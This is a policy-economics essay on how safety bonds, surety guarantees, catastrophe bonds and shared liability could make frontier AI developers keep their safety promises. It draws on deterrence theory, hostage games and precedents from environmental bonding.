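The $400 million is an assumption, and whether it is realistic depends mostly on the developer's size. It would be almost ten months' revenue for a company that only just meets the $500 million revenue threshold in state law, but about a week's for one that takes in $20 billion a year. The largest developers have revenue in the tens of billions, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, has hundreds of billions, mostly from advertising.

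A breach that saves time could plausibly be worth that much. Suppose a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year breaks the access promise and releases a model twenty business days early, and the new model raises its sales by a quarter. Four weeks of extra sales would come to about $385 million. The developer would have to subtract the cost of running the model, which could be a large part of that, but it might also win customers who would otherwise have signed with a rival.

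Ben Gil Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, argues that the first company to release a highly capable model may gain enormous advantages, including market share and easier access to capital. This gives each company a reason to cut corners, even if all of them would prefer to slow down. These advantages could be worth far more than a month's sales and are very hard to estimate.

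If the developer's revenue were $60 billion, the same four weeks would be worth about $1.15 billion, and with a 0.4 chance of proof the forfeiture would have to be about $2.9 billion. A fixed sum can therefore become too small as a developer grows, possibly within the bond's two-year term. Setting forfeitures as a percentage of revenue would be safer. The example's $1 billion is 5 per cent of revenue for a developer with revenue of $20 billion.

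Robin Hanson's fine-insured bounties base the fine on the harm instead of the gain, setting it at the expected harm divided by the probability of detection. Extinction Bounties, a website that proposes rewards for catching people who develop dangerous AI, applies this formula to human extinction. At $10 million per life and 8.2 billion people, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction represents $82 billion of expected harm, before dividing by the probability of detection. A one-in-a-hundred chance represents $820 trillion. Extinction Bounties accepts that nobody could pay such sums and argues that much smaller fines would deter skilled people who have other careers open to them.

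Basing a fine on harm makes sense if the aim is to let people go ahead whenever an activity's benefits exceed its harm. A bond on a promise is meant only to make breaking the promise unprofitable, so the forfeiture only has to exceed what the developer gains by breaking it, which is usually far less than what the public could lose.

### Where the idea comes from

In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) asked how a government could stop its officials from taking bribes. One answer was to pay officials more than they could earn elsewhere, so that an official caught taking a bribe would lose a valuable job. By the arithmetic above, if the chance of getting caught is 0.25, the job has to be worth more than the official's next best option by at least four times the bribe. The government can recover the extra pay by charging officials an entrance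 fee. The fee works much like a bond, because officials pay it at the start and earn it back only if they stay honest.

Becker and Stigler also proposed making enforcers partners of the victims in claiming compensation, an early idea similar to paying rewards out of forfeited money. According to Dickens and colleagues, Becker and Stigler also saw a drawback to large penalties, since employees who stand to lose a lot will spend heavily to fight dismissal in court. A developer would do the same to save $1 billion, and its lawyers' success would lower p.

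*Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) compares such arrangements to an exchange of hostages. It distinguishes threats, which one side makes to get ahead of a rival, from commitments, which parties make to protect a relationship that benefits both. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) shows how this works in a simple game. One player decides whether to trust another, who would gain by abusing that trust. The first player foresees the abuse and refuses, which leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. If the second player can first post a hostage that they would lose by abusing trust, cooperation becomes rational for both as long as the hostage is worth more to that player than the gain from abuse. This is the deterrence condition with p equal to 1, since cheating in the game is always noticed.

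A bond, like a hostage, has to be valuable to the party that gives it, and the holder has to be willing to carry out the threat. David Friedman, in *The Hostage Problem*, recounts a case from twelfth-century England in which neither condition was met. John Marshal gave King Stephen his son William to guarantee a promise to surrender, then used the delay to bring in supplies and troops. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he could father more sons, and Stephen could not bring himself to do it. It is easier to judge the value of money than how much a father values his son, but $1 billion still means much less to Alphabet than to a young company.

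A third line of work concerns companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. An electric utility worth $100 million might likewise build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it has only $100 million to lose. Such *judgment-proof* parties take too many risks and are not careful enough when they do.

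Ben Gil Friedman applies this to frontier AI. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and one estimate puts the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion. Probably no developer could pay for an AI catastrophe on that scale. He proposes making the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible one could not, which would also give them a reason to watch each other.

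Even a bond far smaller than such a loss could make a developer more careful. Shavell compares strict liability, where an injurer pays after any accident, with a negligence rule, where an injurer who took proper care pays nothing. The negligence rule gives a stronger incentive because proper care removes the risk of having to pay, while under strict liability it only reduces that risk. In Shavell's model, injurers under the negligence rule start to take proper care even when their assets are smaller than the harm they might cause.

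A bond on specific promises resembles the negligence rule, because a developer that keeps them forfeits nothing, whatever its model later does.

### What does a bond add to a large fine?

If a legislature raised the maximum fine for a false report to $1 billion, and a court was sure to impose the full fine on proof of a breach, a developer with plenty of money would face the same expected loss as under a $1 billion bond. The fine would deter that developer just as well and cost it less, because it wouldn't have to tie up $1 billion in the meantime.

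A government that could pass and enforce such a fine might not need bonds for its largest developers. But a developer can be fined only for breaking a law, and SB 53 itself does not require the tests or outside access promised in the example. A developer can bond these promises now, without waiting for a legislature. It could also sign a contract to pay if it breaks them, with no deposit, but then the other party would have to collect the money.

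A penalty costs a developer less the longer it takes to collect. If the developer can earn 10 per cent a year on its money, a $1 billion fine that it pays after five years of litigation costs it about $620 million in today's terms. With a 0.4 chance of proof, the expected cost falls from $400 million to about $250 million, so the fine no longer deters a breach worth $400 million. A cash deposit removes the advantage of delay because the developer cannot invest the money while the case goes on. A surety's guarantee removes it only if the surety has to pay promptly and then recovers the money from the developer.

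A bond adds more when the developer might be unable to pay. A company with $150 million that a court could reach would treat a $1 billion fine as a $150 million one, with an expected cost of $60 million. The event that exposes a breach could also ruin the company. If a model helped to cause a disaster, investigators might find the hidden test runs just as the victims' lawsuits arrived. Money posted beforehand would still be available, provided that the law protected it from other creditors.

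Companies too poor to pay a large fine may also be too poor to post a large bond. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) models a rule that requires a minimum level of assets to engage in a risky activity. The rule keeps out those with the least to lose, who would take the least care, but also some people whose activity would do more good than harm, so the best requirement in the model is always lower than the full harm someone might cause. Shavell's earlier paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of damage but has an expected loss of only about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude operators who would gladly pay the $100,000.

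A mandatory $1 billion bond could exclude a careful developer with revenue of $500 million in the same way. A bond set at 5 per cent of revenue would be $25 million for that developer, which could be enough because it would also gain less from a breach. On the same assumptions as before, releasing a model four weeks early would bring it a little under $10 million. If the chance of proving the breach were 0.4, a $25 million bond would be just enough to deter the early release.

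### What could outsiders learn from a voluntary bond?

A developer that expects to keep its promises has less to fear from a bond than one that doesn't, so customers and regulators might learn something from a developer's willingness to post one. Suppose keeping the $1 billion tied up or guaranteed costs $20 million a year. A careful developer with a 1 per cent chance each year of forfeiting the whole sum, perhaps through an accident or a mistaken ruling, expects to pay $20 million plus $10 million, or $30 million a year. A careless developer with a 20 per cent chance expects to pay $20 million plus $200 million, or $220 million a year.

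If posting the bond is worth between $30 million and $220 million a year to each developer, only the careful one will post it. Economists call this a separating equilibrium because the two kinds of developer make different choices, so outsiders can tell them apart. The careless developer might instead become careful and post the bond, if doing both cost less than the benefit of posting. The bond would then have improved its behaviour, but outsiders could no longer tell which developer had been careful to begin with.

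The benefit of posting a bond could come from banks or hospitals that prefer a bonded supplier, from government purchasing rules, from lower insurance premiums or from researchers who want to work for a careful company. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the extra profit would have to be between $30 million and $220 million, or 0.15 to 1.1 per cent of revenue. If customers are indifferent and governments offer nothing in return, even careful developers will not post bonds.

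The benefit of posting a bond can also be too large. It probably grows with the size of the business, while the cost of a $1 billion bond does not. If a bond raised annual profits by half a per cent of revenue, a developer with $60 billion in revenue would gain $300 million a year and would post the bond even if it was careless. A fixed bond from a very large company is therefore weak evidence of how careful the company is.

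The bond also fails to separate careful developers from careless ones if carelessness rarely leads to forfeiture. Suppose outsiders find so few breaches that the careless developer has only a 2 per cent chance of losing the bond. It then expects to pay $40 million a year, $10 million more than the careful one, and almost any benefit that attracts one will attract both. Vague promises have the same effect. Wrongful forfeitures also narrow the gap, by raising the careful developer's costs. The calculation also assumes that developers know how careful they are. A developer that has a 20 per cent chance of forfeiture but sincerely believes the chance is 1 per cent will still post the bond.

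A larger bond widens the gap but may drive away the developers it is meant to identify. If the carrying cost rises in proportion to the bond, a careful developer would expect to pay $300 million a year for a $10 billion bond. Raub reaches a similar conclusion in a fuller version of the hostage game, where an honest player can lose the hostage through bad luck. The hostage must be valuable enough to bind a dishonest player but not so valuable that an honest one refuses to post it. It signals honesty only if posting it costs honest players less than dishonest ones.

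Experiments give more support to the direct effect of bonds than to their value as a signal. *Efficiency in the trust game* (2008) reports on a laboratory game in which players could put money in escrow before asking for trust. When they chose a high amount, players captured the gains from cooperation. The results were similar when the experimenters imposed the amount, and there was only weak evidence of signalling. A laboratory game is very different from a $1 billion bond, but these results are a reason not to base the case for bonds on what posting one reveals about a developer's character.

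### Why should some breaches cost more than others?

The simplest bond would forfeit the whole $1 billion for any breach. A developer that reported an incident one day late would lose all of it, and so would have a strong reason to conceal the incident instead. Such a bond lacks what economists call *marginal deterrence*, the incentive not to commit a more serious offence in place of a lesser one. If the punishment for a small theft is death, a thief faces no greater punishment for stealing a fortune. Dickens and colleagues trace the point to Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974), and note that an employer could solve the problem by making workers forfeit a larger share of their bond for a more serious offence.

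The amounts should also reflect how easy each breach is to prove. An outside evaluator knows how many days it had with a model, so a short access period would be almost impossible to hide. Missing safeguards and false reports are harder to prove. The table gives one possible schedule for the example, with assumed chances of proof.

| Breach | Forfeiture | Chance of proof | Largest gain deterred |
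|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report one day late | $10 million | 0.5 | $5 million |
| Evaluator gets ten business days instead of twenty | $250 million | 0.9 | $225 million |
| Report omits test runs above the danger threshold | $200 million | 0.4 | $80 million |
| Release without the prescribed safeguards | $1 billion | 0.4 | $400 million |

The access forfeiture looks large enough. It would deter a developer who stood to gain up to $225 million, and releasing ten business days early would be worth about $190 million to the developer with $20 billion in revenue. The $200 million forfeiture for a false report is too low if hiding the runs is worth $400 million.

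A larger forfeiture for deliberate deceit would help, but perhaps not enough. Suppose a claimant can prove the omission in 40 per cent of cases, and in half of those can also prove that the developer knew about it. If the developer loses $200 million for the omission alone and the full $1 billion for a knowing one, its expected loss is $40 million plus $200 million, or $240 million. The forfeiture for a knowing omission would have to be $1.8 billion to deter a $400 million gain. Taking $1 billion for every omission would also work, but it would punish a failure to check the logs as severely as fraud. Raising the chance of proof enough would make both changes unnecessary.

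Even a graded bond can run out. If the developer lost the full $1 billion in the ninth month, it would have nothing at stake for the remaining fifteen months. The site Extinction Bounties raises a similar worry that someone might pay a $1 million fine for the chance to keep working in secret for months. It would let bounty hunters file again for each new period. The terms of a bond could likewise treat each further week of a breach as a new breach and require the developer to restore the full sum after each forfeiture.

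### What happens when developers are racing?

The discussion so far has focused on a single developer's choice. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model two developers racing for a large prize over an average of 100 rounds in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money, or skips them and moves faster. A developer that wins by skipping them may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned. The model uses evolutionary game theory, so developers in a population of 100 tend to copy those that are doing better rather than work out the best strategy.

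The outcome depends on the probability of disaster and on s, the speed of an unsafe developer relative to a safe one. If the probability is above 1 − 1/(3s), safe behaviour spreads without any help. If it is below 1 − 1/s, unsafe behaviour spreads, and the developers as a group are better off for it. Between those values, unsafe behaviour spreads even though the group would do better if everyone were safe. If an unsafe developer moves one and a half times as fast as a safe one, this middle range runs from about 33 to 78 per cent.

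Punishing all unsafe behaviour can reduce it in the dilemma zone, but when punishment is effective and places little burden on the punisher, it also suppresses risk-taking when the risk is low, which is beneficial in the model. Han and colleagues therefore let the developers commit to safety before the race. The commitment takes effect only if both agree, and if one then breaks it, its rival or an outside institution slows the violator down. A developer that openly declines to commit faces no punishment.

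Commitments backed by punishment produced better results than punishment alone. At low probabilities of disaster, most developers declined to commit and took risks. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the most successful strategy was to commit, punish cheating, and take precautions only if the other developer also committed. However, the sanction had to be effective. Some developers that made false commitments survived when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat. Weaker institutional sanctions also reduced unsafe behaviour less in the dilemma zone.

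The model makes voluntary commitments look better than they might be in practice. In it, a disaster wipes out the reckless developer's earnings but harms no one outside the race. If the model included harm to the public, risk-taking would be beneficial in fewer cases, and letting developers opt out would be harder to defend. Cheating is also always detected in the model, so p is effectively 1. And the sanction is a loss of speed, which may matter more to a developer in a race than money does.

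Still, the successful strategy in the dilemma zone suggests a weakness in a bond that one developer posts alone. A developer that waits twenty business days for an outside evaluation may fall a month behind rivals that made no such promise. If the rivals had posted the same bond, it could wait without falling behind, though each developer would still be tempted to cheat to gain a month's lead. The forfeiture would therefore need to be just as large, but developers would have less reason to refuse the bond. To arrange this, each developer could sign a bond that takes effect only when a named group of rivals has signed too.

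## Who would guarantee the money, and on what terms?

Construction companies that have to guarantee their work rarely put up the full sum in cash. They usually pay a surety to promise the money, and an AI developer could do the same with a $1 billion safety bond. A trustee could instead hold the cash, a bank could promise to pay, or the developer could make the promise itself without any backing.

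### From application to repayment

Many surety bonds guarantee building work, but they can also guarantee compliance with a law or regulation, according to *Surety bonds are an essential risk management tool*, a page from SFAA, the American surety industry's trade association. A bond on safety promises would be closer to a compliance bond.

The developer would start by applying to a surety, often through a broker, and sharing its financial records. NASBP's *About Surety Bonding* explains that sureties treat the decision to issue a bond as a form of lending. With a building contractor, the surety looks at credit history, finances, experience, equipment, work in progress, management and character. For an AI developer, it would also want to know about the testing team, the logs and the company's record of keeping earlier promises. Few sureties have staff who could judge these, so most would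 probably need to hire an outside evaluator.

Before issuing the bond, the surety has the developer sign an indemnity agreement, a promise to repay whatever the surety loses or spends because of the bond. NASBP notes that sureties almost always want the owners to sign too, and often want affiliated companies to sign. If the developer were a subsidiary of a much richer company, the parent's signature would matter most. The developer then pays a premium, which it does not get back even if it keeps all five promises.

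Suppose the adjudicator finds that the developer left four test runs out of its report, and the beneficiary claims $200 million. In construction, the project owner must declare the contractor in default, and the surety then investigates before settling the claim. Arizona Department of Transportation's *Importance Of Surety Bonds* (2019) explains that the investigation protects a contractor whom the owner has wrongly declared in default. The surety can often choose a remedy other than payment, such as bringing in a replacement contractor. Replacing the developer would not undo a false report, so a safety bond should require payment. It should also make the adjudicator's finding binding on the surety, which might otherwise investigate the whole dispute again.

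The surety pays the $200 million, then bills the developer for that amount plus its own costs, so the developer still bears the expected cost of hiding the runs. A developer fully insured against forfeiture would lose only what the insurer later added to its premiums.

### What would a surety charge?

Surety Bonds Direct's *Everything You Need to Know About the Surety Underwriting Process* puts the usual premium at 1 to 3 per cent of the bond for applicants with good credit. *How Surety Bonds Work* gives 1 to 5 per cent for a typical contractor, with the largest and most secure companies paying least, and Wall Street Prep's *Surety Bond* gives 1 to 15 per cent. These general guides cover ordinary bonds, but a surety would negotiate the price of a $1 billion bond individually.

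If the surety charged the premium each year, a rate of 1 to 3 per cent would cost the developer in the example $10 million to $30 million a year, or $20 million to $60 million over the two years. A developer with weak finances might pay 5 to 15 per cent, or $50 million to $150 million a year. The earlier calculation assumed that keeping the bond in place would cost $20 million a year, which is a 2 per cent premium.

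Sureties are currently very profitable at such prices. The industry's net profit margin was 45.6 per cent in 2024, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best reported in Risk & Insurance's *Surety Insurers Hit Record Profits, But Federal Infrastructure Boom Nears End*. Losses came to 20.5 per cent of premiums in the first three quarters of 2025. At that ratio, a surety charging $20 million a year for a $1 billion bond would expect to lose about $4 million a year, equivalent to losing the full $1 billion once every 250 years.

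The surety loses money only if the developer forfeits the bond and also fails to repay the surety. Suppose a careless but rich developer has a 20 per cent chance of forfeiting a whole $1 billion bond in a year and a 1 per cent chance of being unable to repay. If the two risks are independent, the surety's expected loss is $1 billion × 0.20 × 0.01, or $2 million. On the same assumption, a careful but poor developer with a 1 per cent chance of forfeiture and a 30 per cent chance of being unable to repay has an expected cost to the surety of $3 million. The careless developer could therefore get the lower premium, so outsiders should not treat a low premium as a sign of safety.

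### Cash, a bank's promise or the developer's own

In a cash *escrow*, a neutral trustee holds the money and releases it when an agreed condition is met. The cost depends on what the developer would otherwise do with the cash. If it could earn 10 per cent in its business and the escrow account earns 4 per cent, a $1 billion deposit costs it $60 million a year. A developer that already keeps large sums in safe investments gives up much less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. It could deposit $1 billion, less than 1 per cent of that, and have the trustee hold the same kind of investments. But Anthropic has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing, so it will eventually need its cash for other things.

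A *standby letter of credit* is a bank's promise to pay the beneficiary when the bank receives specified documents. The bank then recovers the money from the developer, much as a surety does. It charges a yearly fee, and the letter usually reduces how much else the developer can borrow from it. With a *self-guarantee*, the developer promises to pay from its own funds. Regulators have accepted self-guarantees from some coal companies.

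| Security | Yearly cost on $1 billion | Speed of payment | If the developer goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash in escrow | Close to nothing for a cash-rich developer, $60 million in the example above | Days after the release condition is met | Usually safe if the developer has given up control of the account |
| Standby letter of credit | Typically a few per cent or less, depending on credit | About a week after the bank receives the right documents | The bank still owes the money |
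| Surety bond | $10 million to $30 million with good credit | Often weeks or months, because the surety investigates | The surety still owes the money |
| Self-guarantee | Almost nothing | As long as it takes to collect from the developer | The beneficiary joins the other unsecured creditors |

A bank or surety pays from its own funds, so the developer's bankruptcy does not normally excuse it from paying. Escrow needs more careful drafting because the developer has a right to get the deposit back if it keeps its promises, and its creditors may argue that the deposit belongs to them. Even if the creditors lose, a bankruptcy court could delay the deposit's release. Banks and sureties can fail too, so the bond should require a highly rated guarantor and oblige the developer to replace one whose rating falls.

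If a developer guarantees its own bond, the guarantee adds little to a contract in which the developer agrees to pay a fixed sum. Large companies could make the guarantee look more substantial by using a *captive*, a subsidiary that insures its own parent. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that Google and Microsoft already have captives. The bond's terms should therefore exclude guarantors that the developer owns, unless they hold enough money beyond the parent's reach.

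### Pay first or prove first?

The surety bond described so far is *conditional*, meaning the beneficiary must establish a breach before it gets paid. Under an *on-demand* guarantee, the bank pays as soon as it receives a demand in the right form. If the developer thinks the demand was wrong, it has to repay the bank and then sue the beneficiary. On-demand guarantees are common in international construction, where a customer may not want to spend years in a foreign court before being paid.

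Many of these guarantees adopt the International Chamber of Commerce's Uniform Rules for Demand Guarantees (URDG 758), in force since 2010. The rules apply only if the guarantee incorporates them. They make the bank's duty to pay independent of the underlying contract, so the bank examines documents and does not investigate whether anyone breached the contract. The beneficiary must normally state how the other party is in breach, but does not have to prove it. The bank has five business days to check the demand.

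Courts make a narrow exception for fraud. In the United States, the Uniform Commercial Code lets a court stop payment on a letter of credit if a required document is forged or materially fraudulent, or if payment would facilitate a material fraud by the beneficiary. A beneficiary that honestly makes a weak claim is not committing fraud. English courts generally require clear evidence of fraud that the bank knows about, while courts in Singapore may also block a demand that is unconscionable.

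Because the exception is narrow, beneficiaries can make *unfair calls*, demanding money they are not owed. In *Edward Owen Engineering v Barclays Bank* (1977), an English company had agreed to supply greenhouses to customers in Libya. The customers did not provide the letter of credit that the contract required, so the company withdrew. They then called its performance guarantee, which was payable on demand without proof, and the Court of Appeal held that the bank had to honour it. A beneficiary can also threaten a call to extract concessions. A common version is "extend or pay", a demand for the money unless the guarantee is extended. URDG 758 lets the bank suspend payment for up to 30 days after such a demand.

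Developers are unlikely to let a state agency or public fund take $1 billion just by sending a letter. But under a fully conditional bond, the surety can contest a claim for months. The best compromise is probably a standby letter of credit or on-demand guarantee that requires, along with the demand, the adjudicator's signed decision stating that a trigger occurred and how much is due. The bank would only have to check that the decision was genuine and the amount matched. The developer could argue its case before the adjudicator but could not delay payment by repeating its arguments to the bank.

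### Would a surety write this bond?

The limits on American federal bonds suggest that two or three large sureties could cover $1 billion between them, though those limits do not govern a purely private or state bond. Each surety's limit per bond comes from a long-standing "10 percent limitation" based on its capital and surplus, according to Federal Register (2022). U.S. Treasury's *List of Certified Companies* (2024) gives limits of $1.38 billion for Auto-Owners Insurance, $757 million for Berkley Insurance and $729 million for Cincinnati Insurance. Under U.S. Treasury's *Department Circular 570* (2026), a company may exceed its limit if it shares the excess with other sureties or reinsures it.

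Sureties that could write such a bond might not want to. Merchants Bonding's *2025 Annual Report* lists $305 million in premiums and a market share of about 2.6 per cent, which implies industry premiums of roughly $12 billion a year. An unrecovered loss of $1 billion would be about a twelfth of that. If six frontier developers each bought a $1 billion bond at 2 per cent, the sureties would collect $120 million a year, and one such loss would equal more than eight years of those premiums. With so few clients, the sureties could not count on premiums from some developers to cover losses on others. A collapse in the value of AI companies could also leave several developers unable to repay the sureties at the same time.

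Sureties have no record of past forfeitures from which to estimate a price. Trout, who works for a company that helps insure AI risks, thinks the lack of data is a poor reason to despair, since every new risk starts without a loss history and AI systems are cheap to test. Insurers also had very little data when nuclear power was new, but by the 1970s they estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years. That estimate proved to be the right order of magnitude, unlike a government report's estimate of one per 20,000. The precedent is encouraging, but a surety for a safety bond would need to predict whether executives will tell the truth under pressure, and it would learn little about that from testing a model.

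An insurer would have serious difficulty covering deliberate acts. California, for instance, bars insurers from covering losses caused by an insured's wilful acts. A surety can guarantee against deliberate default because it expects the developer to repay it. But a developer may be most tempted to hide bad results when it is short of money and needs a successful release, which is also when it is least able to repay. The two risks in the premium calculation, forfeiture and failure to repay, then rise together, so the surety's expected loss is higher than multiplying their probabilities suggests.

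A surety would ask for collateral, and from a developer with weak finances it might want the full $1 billion. That developer could instead put the cash in escrow and save the premium. For a developer with tens of billions in cash and good credit, either its own or its parent's, the bond looks much more like an ordinary credit decision, and some sureties would probably write it. Surety bonds are therefore likely to be easiest to get for the developers most clearly able to pay.

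### Insurers are pulling back from AI

The wider insurance market gives sureties reason for caution. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an April report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026.

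Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced an optional exclusion this year for losses arising from generative AI. One version removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to Carrier Management (2026). Jones Day (2026) reports that Berkley Insurance, which has one of the larger federal surety limits, has introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion. These exclusions apply to liability policies and do not stop the same companies from writing surety bonds, but a company that has just excluded AI from its liability cover may hesitate to take on AI risk through bonds.

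Some specialist insurers do cover AI risks. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. CSIS puts the limits of these specialist products at no more than $25 million to $50 million per customer, which is at most a twentieth of the bond in the example. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that there may be no single insurer with the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026).

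These figures concern damage, which has no obvious upper limit. CSIS finds that generative AI fails three of the insurance industry's nine tests of insurability: the maximum possible loss, the frequency of losses, and the difference between what the insurer and the customer know. A safety bond solves only the first problem, by capping what the guarantor can owe at $1 billion plus its costs. Third-party logs and the outside audits that Illinois will require could help a surety see whether a developer keeps its promises, but it will take years to learn how often developers break them.

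### Investors who pay after a disaster

Investors might cover catastrophes that insurers will not. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes AI *catastrophe bonds*, modelled on those that already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. A developer would set up a separate legal entity to hold investors' money as collateral, and would pay the investors a yearly coupon. If a defined disaster occurred, the investors would lose some or all of the collateral, which would go towards the damage.

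The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2 per cent a year. Investors would want much more than that for a risk so poorly understood, so the proposal adds four to six times the expected loss, for a coupon of 10 to 14 per cent. On $1 billion, that would be $100 million to $140 million a year, several times a surety's likely premium. Investors would charge more partly because, unlike a surety, they could not recover their losses from the developer. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would buy about $350 million to $500 million of cover.

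Unlike a safety bond, a catastrophe bond can bring in outside money for victims even when nobody broke a promise. But it does little to punish a breach. The developer loses none of the collateral when disaster strikes, and the four hidden runs would trigger no payment. AI Frontiers would add an incentive by tying the coupon to an independent index of each developer's safety practices. A poor rating that raised the coupon on $1 billion from 10 to 14 per cent would cost the developer an extra $40 million a year. That is a useful reward for measurable safety work, provided the rating agency can tell when a developer misreports its tests.

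Paying only after a court awards damages is accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a certain quantity of resources, is faster, but the event may not correspond to real harm. A third option is to pay when AI-related losses across the industry pass a threshold. This avoids arguments about who caused the losses, but one developer's carelessness could trigger payment for every developer.

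Under a variant called *AI risk bonds*, each developer would define the bad outcome that would cause investors to lose principal, and accredited auditors would rate the developer's risk management. The underlying economic model predicts that investors will accept a lower return if they expect the system to do less harm or, usually, if they are more certain about its effects. This would reward developers for disclosing more. Letting developers define the outcome is riskier, because investors who want to keep their principal would prefer a definition that is almost never met, and could accept a lower return from a developer that chose one. Someone who represents potential victims would need to approve the definition.

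### Rivals who pay for one another

Under Friedman's plan, called shared residual liability, rivals would cover what a developer cannot pay. Suppose a court finds one developer liable for $50 billion, but the developer can pay only $20 billion. Its rivals would owe the remaining $30 billion, divided according to how risky each company is. A company with a quarter of the rivals' combined risk score would pay $7.5 billion. The score could depend on computing power, model size and AI revenue. American deposit insurance similarly charges banks according to measures of their risk.

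This plan could raise far more than any bond under discussion, without locking up money in advance. Rivals, who understand the technology better than most regulators, might also press each other for audits and shared safety tools. But it requires legislation, and it does nothing until a court has found someone liable for enormous damage. A developer might also take more risks if it knew its competitors would share the cost. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible company exhaust its own resources first, although he accepts that ruining a company close to a safety breakthrough could be a mistake. Lawmakers could instead set a lower threshold and treat the rivals' payments as loans the company must repay.

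Developers could use part of this idea without a catastrophe or a new liability law. Trout suggests that they form a *mutual*, a nonprofit insurer owned by its policyholders, as operators of American nuclear plants have done for some of their risks. A mutual could also guarantee its members' safety bonds. It would pay the $200 million for the false report and recover it from the developer responsible, and the other members would cover whatever that developer could not repay. The other members would therefore have a financial reason to insist on reliable logs before the mutual issued a bond. The mutual's staff would need to be independent enough to inspect those logs without passing one member's secrets to another. The adjudicator would have to be independent of the mutual, because its members would save money whenever a claim against an insolvent developer failed.

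## What happened when mines, oil wells and other polluters had to post bonds?

Sureties have no loss history for promises about AI, but American regulators have required bonds from miners, drillers and waste companies for decades. There is equally good evidence that these bonds improve behaviour and that regulators set them too low.

### A deposit against the worst case

Costanza and Perrings (1990), in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, proposed a more ambitious bond than most regulators have tried. A firm whose activity might harm the environment would deposit a sum equal to the current best estimate of the largest damage it could do. The money would earn interest in an escrow account. The firm would get it back, with part of the interest, only if it could prove that the damage had not occurred or would not. If there was damage, the deposit would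 pay for repairs and compensate the people harmed.

Suppose a company wants to use a new solvent that might, at worst, cause $50 million of damage to groundwater. Under ordinary liability law, the neighbours would have to show that the solvent had harmed them, perhaps years later. With the bond, the company can't use its $50 million for as long as nobody knows whether the solvent is dangerous, which moves the burden of proof from the public to the company.

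The deposit also gives the company a reason to do research. If the company could earn 10 per cent on its money elsewhere and receives 3 per cent from the escrow account, the deposit costs it $3.5 million a year. A study that convinces the regulator that the worst case is only $20 million would release $30 million and save the company $2.1 million a year. Perrings argues in *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research* that when an activity has no historical precedent, experiments done in advance are the only source of information about its future effects. New frontier models fit this case fairly well.

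The design would not work if applied literally to AI, because the worst case could run into trillions of dollars and no developer could prove that a model will never cause harm. The $1 billion bond in the example is much smaller and leaves the burden of proof with the claimant. The developer could still bear that burden for the completeness and accuracy of the test records. It might get its money back only after an auditor had confirmed that the trustee's log of test runs was complete and matched the published reports, so missing records would count against the developer instead of protecting it.

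Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy (1991), in *Limits to Environmental Bonds*, used research on workers' bonds to look for weaknesses in environmental bonds. They concentrated on moral hazard, liquidity constraints and legal restrictions. A regulator that keeps forfeited money may be tempted to find fault, as may an employer who holds a worker's bond. A careful firm with little cash may be unable to raise the deposit. The law may also limit what a firm can agree to forfeit, and no contract can anticipate every outcome.

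The main example was agricultural pollution with no single source, such as fertiliser that runs off many farms into one river. A regulator can measure the pollution in the river but can't easily tell which farm it came from, and so doesn't know whose bond to take.

### How American rules worked in practice

American law generally requires less than a worst-case deposit. Operators of landfills, oil tankers, hazardous-waste plants, underground fuel tanks, wells, mines and nuclear power stations must show in advance that they can meet certain future obligations. *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* (Boyd 2001) reviewed these "financial assurance" rules. A company can usually comply by buying insurance or a surety bond, obtaining a letter of credit or setting up a trust fund. Most programmes also let a company comply just by showing that it is wealthy.

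The rules exist because some companies leave without paying. Boyd reports that the United States had about 190,000 abandoned underground petroleum tanks, and that a federal fund for cleaning up oil spills had recovered only 19 per cent of its spending from the companies responsible. In a study of 40 medium-sized waste-disposal firms, 37 had obligations larger than their net worth. Some firms deliberately avoid paying, for instance by keeping few assets in the company that carries the risk. Boyd cites research suggesting that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small American corporations by 20 per cent between 1967 and 1980.

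Boyd concluded that financial assurance had significantly improved cost recovery, deterrence and enforcement, although some programmes required too little money and others accepted weak security. He also valued the scrutiny by insurers, sureties and banks, which check a polluter's finances and risks for their own commercial reasons. He based this judgment on a review of many programmes, and noted that there had been relatively little analysis of how the rules worked in practice.

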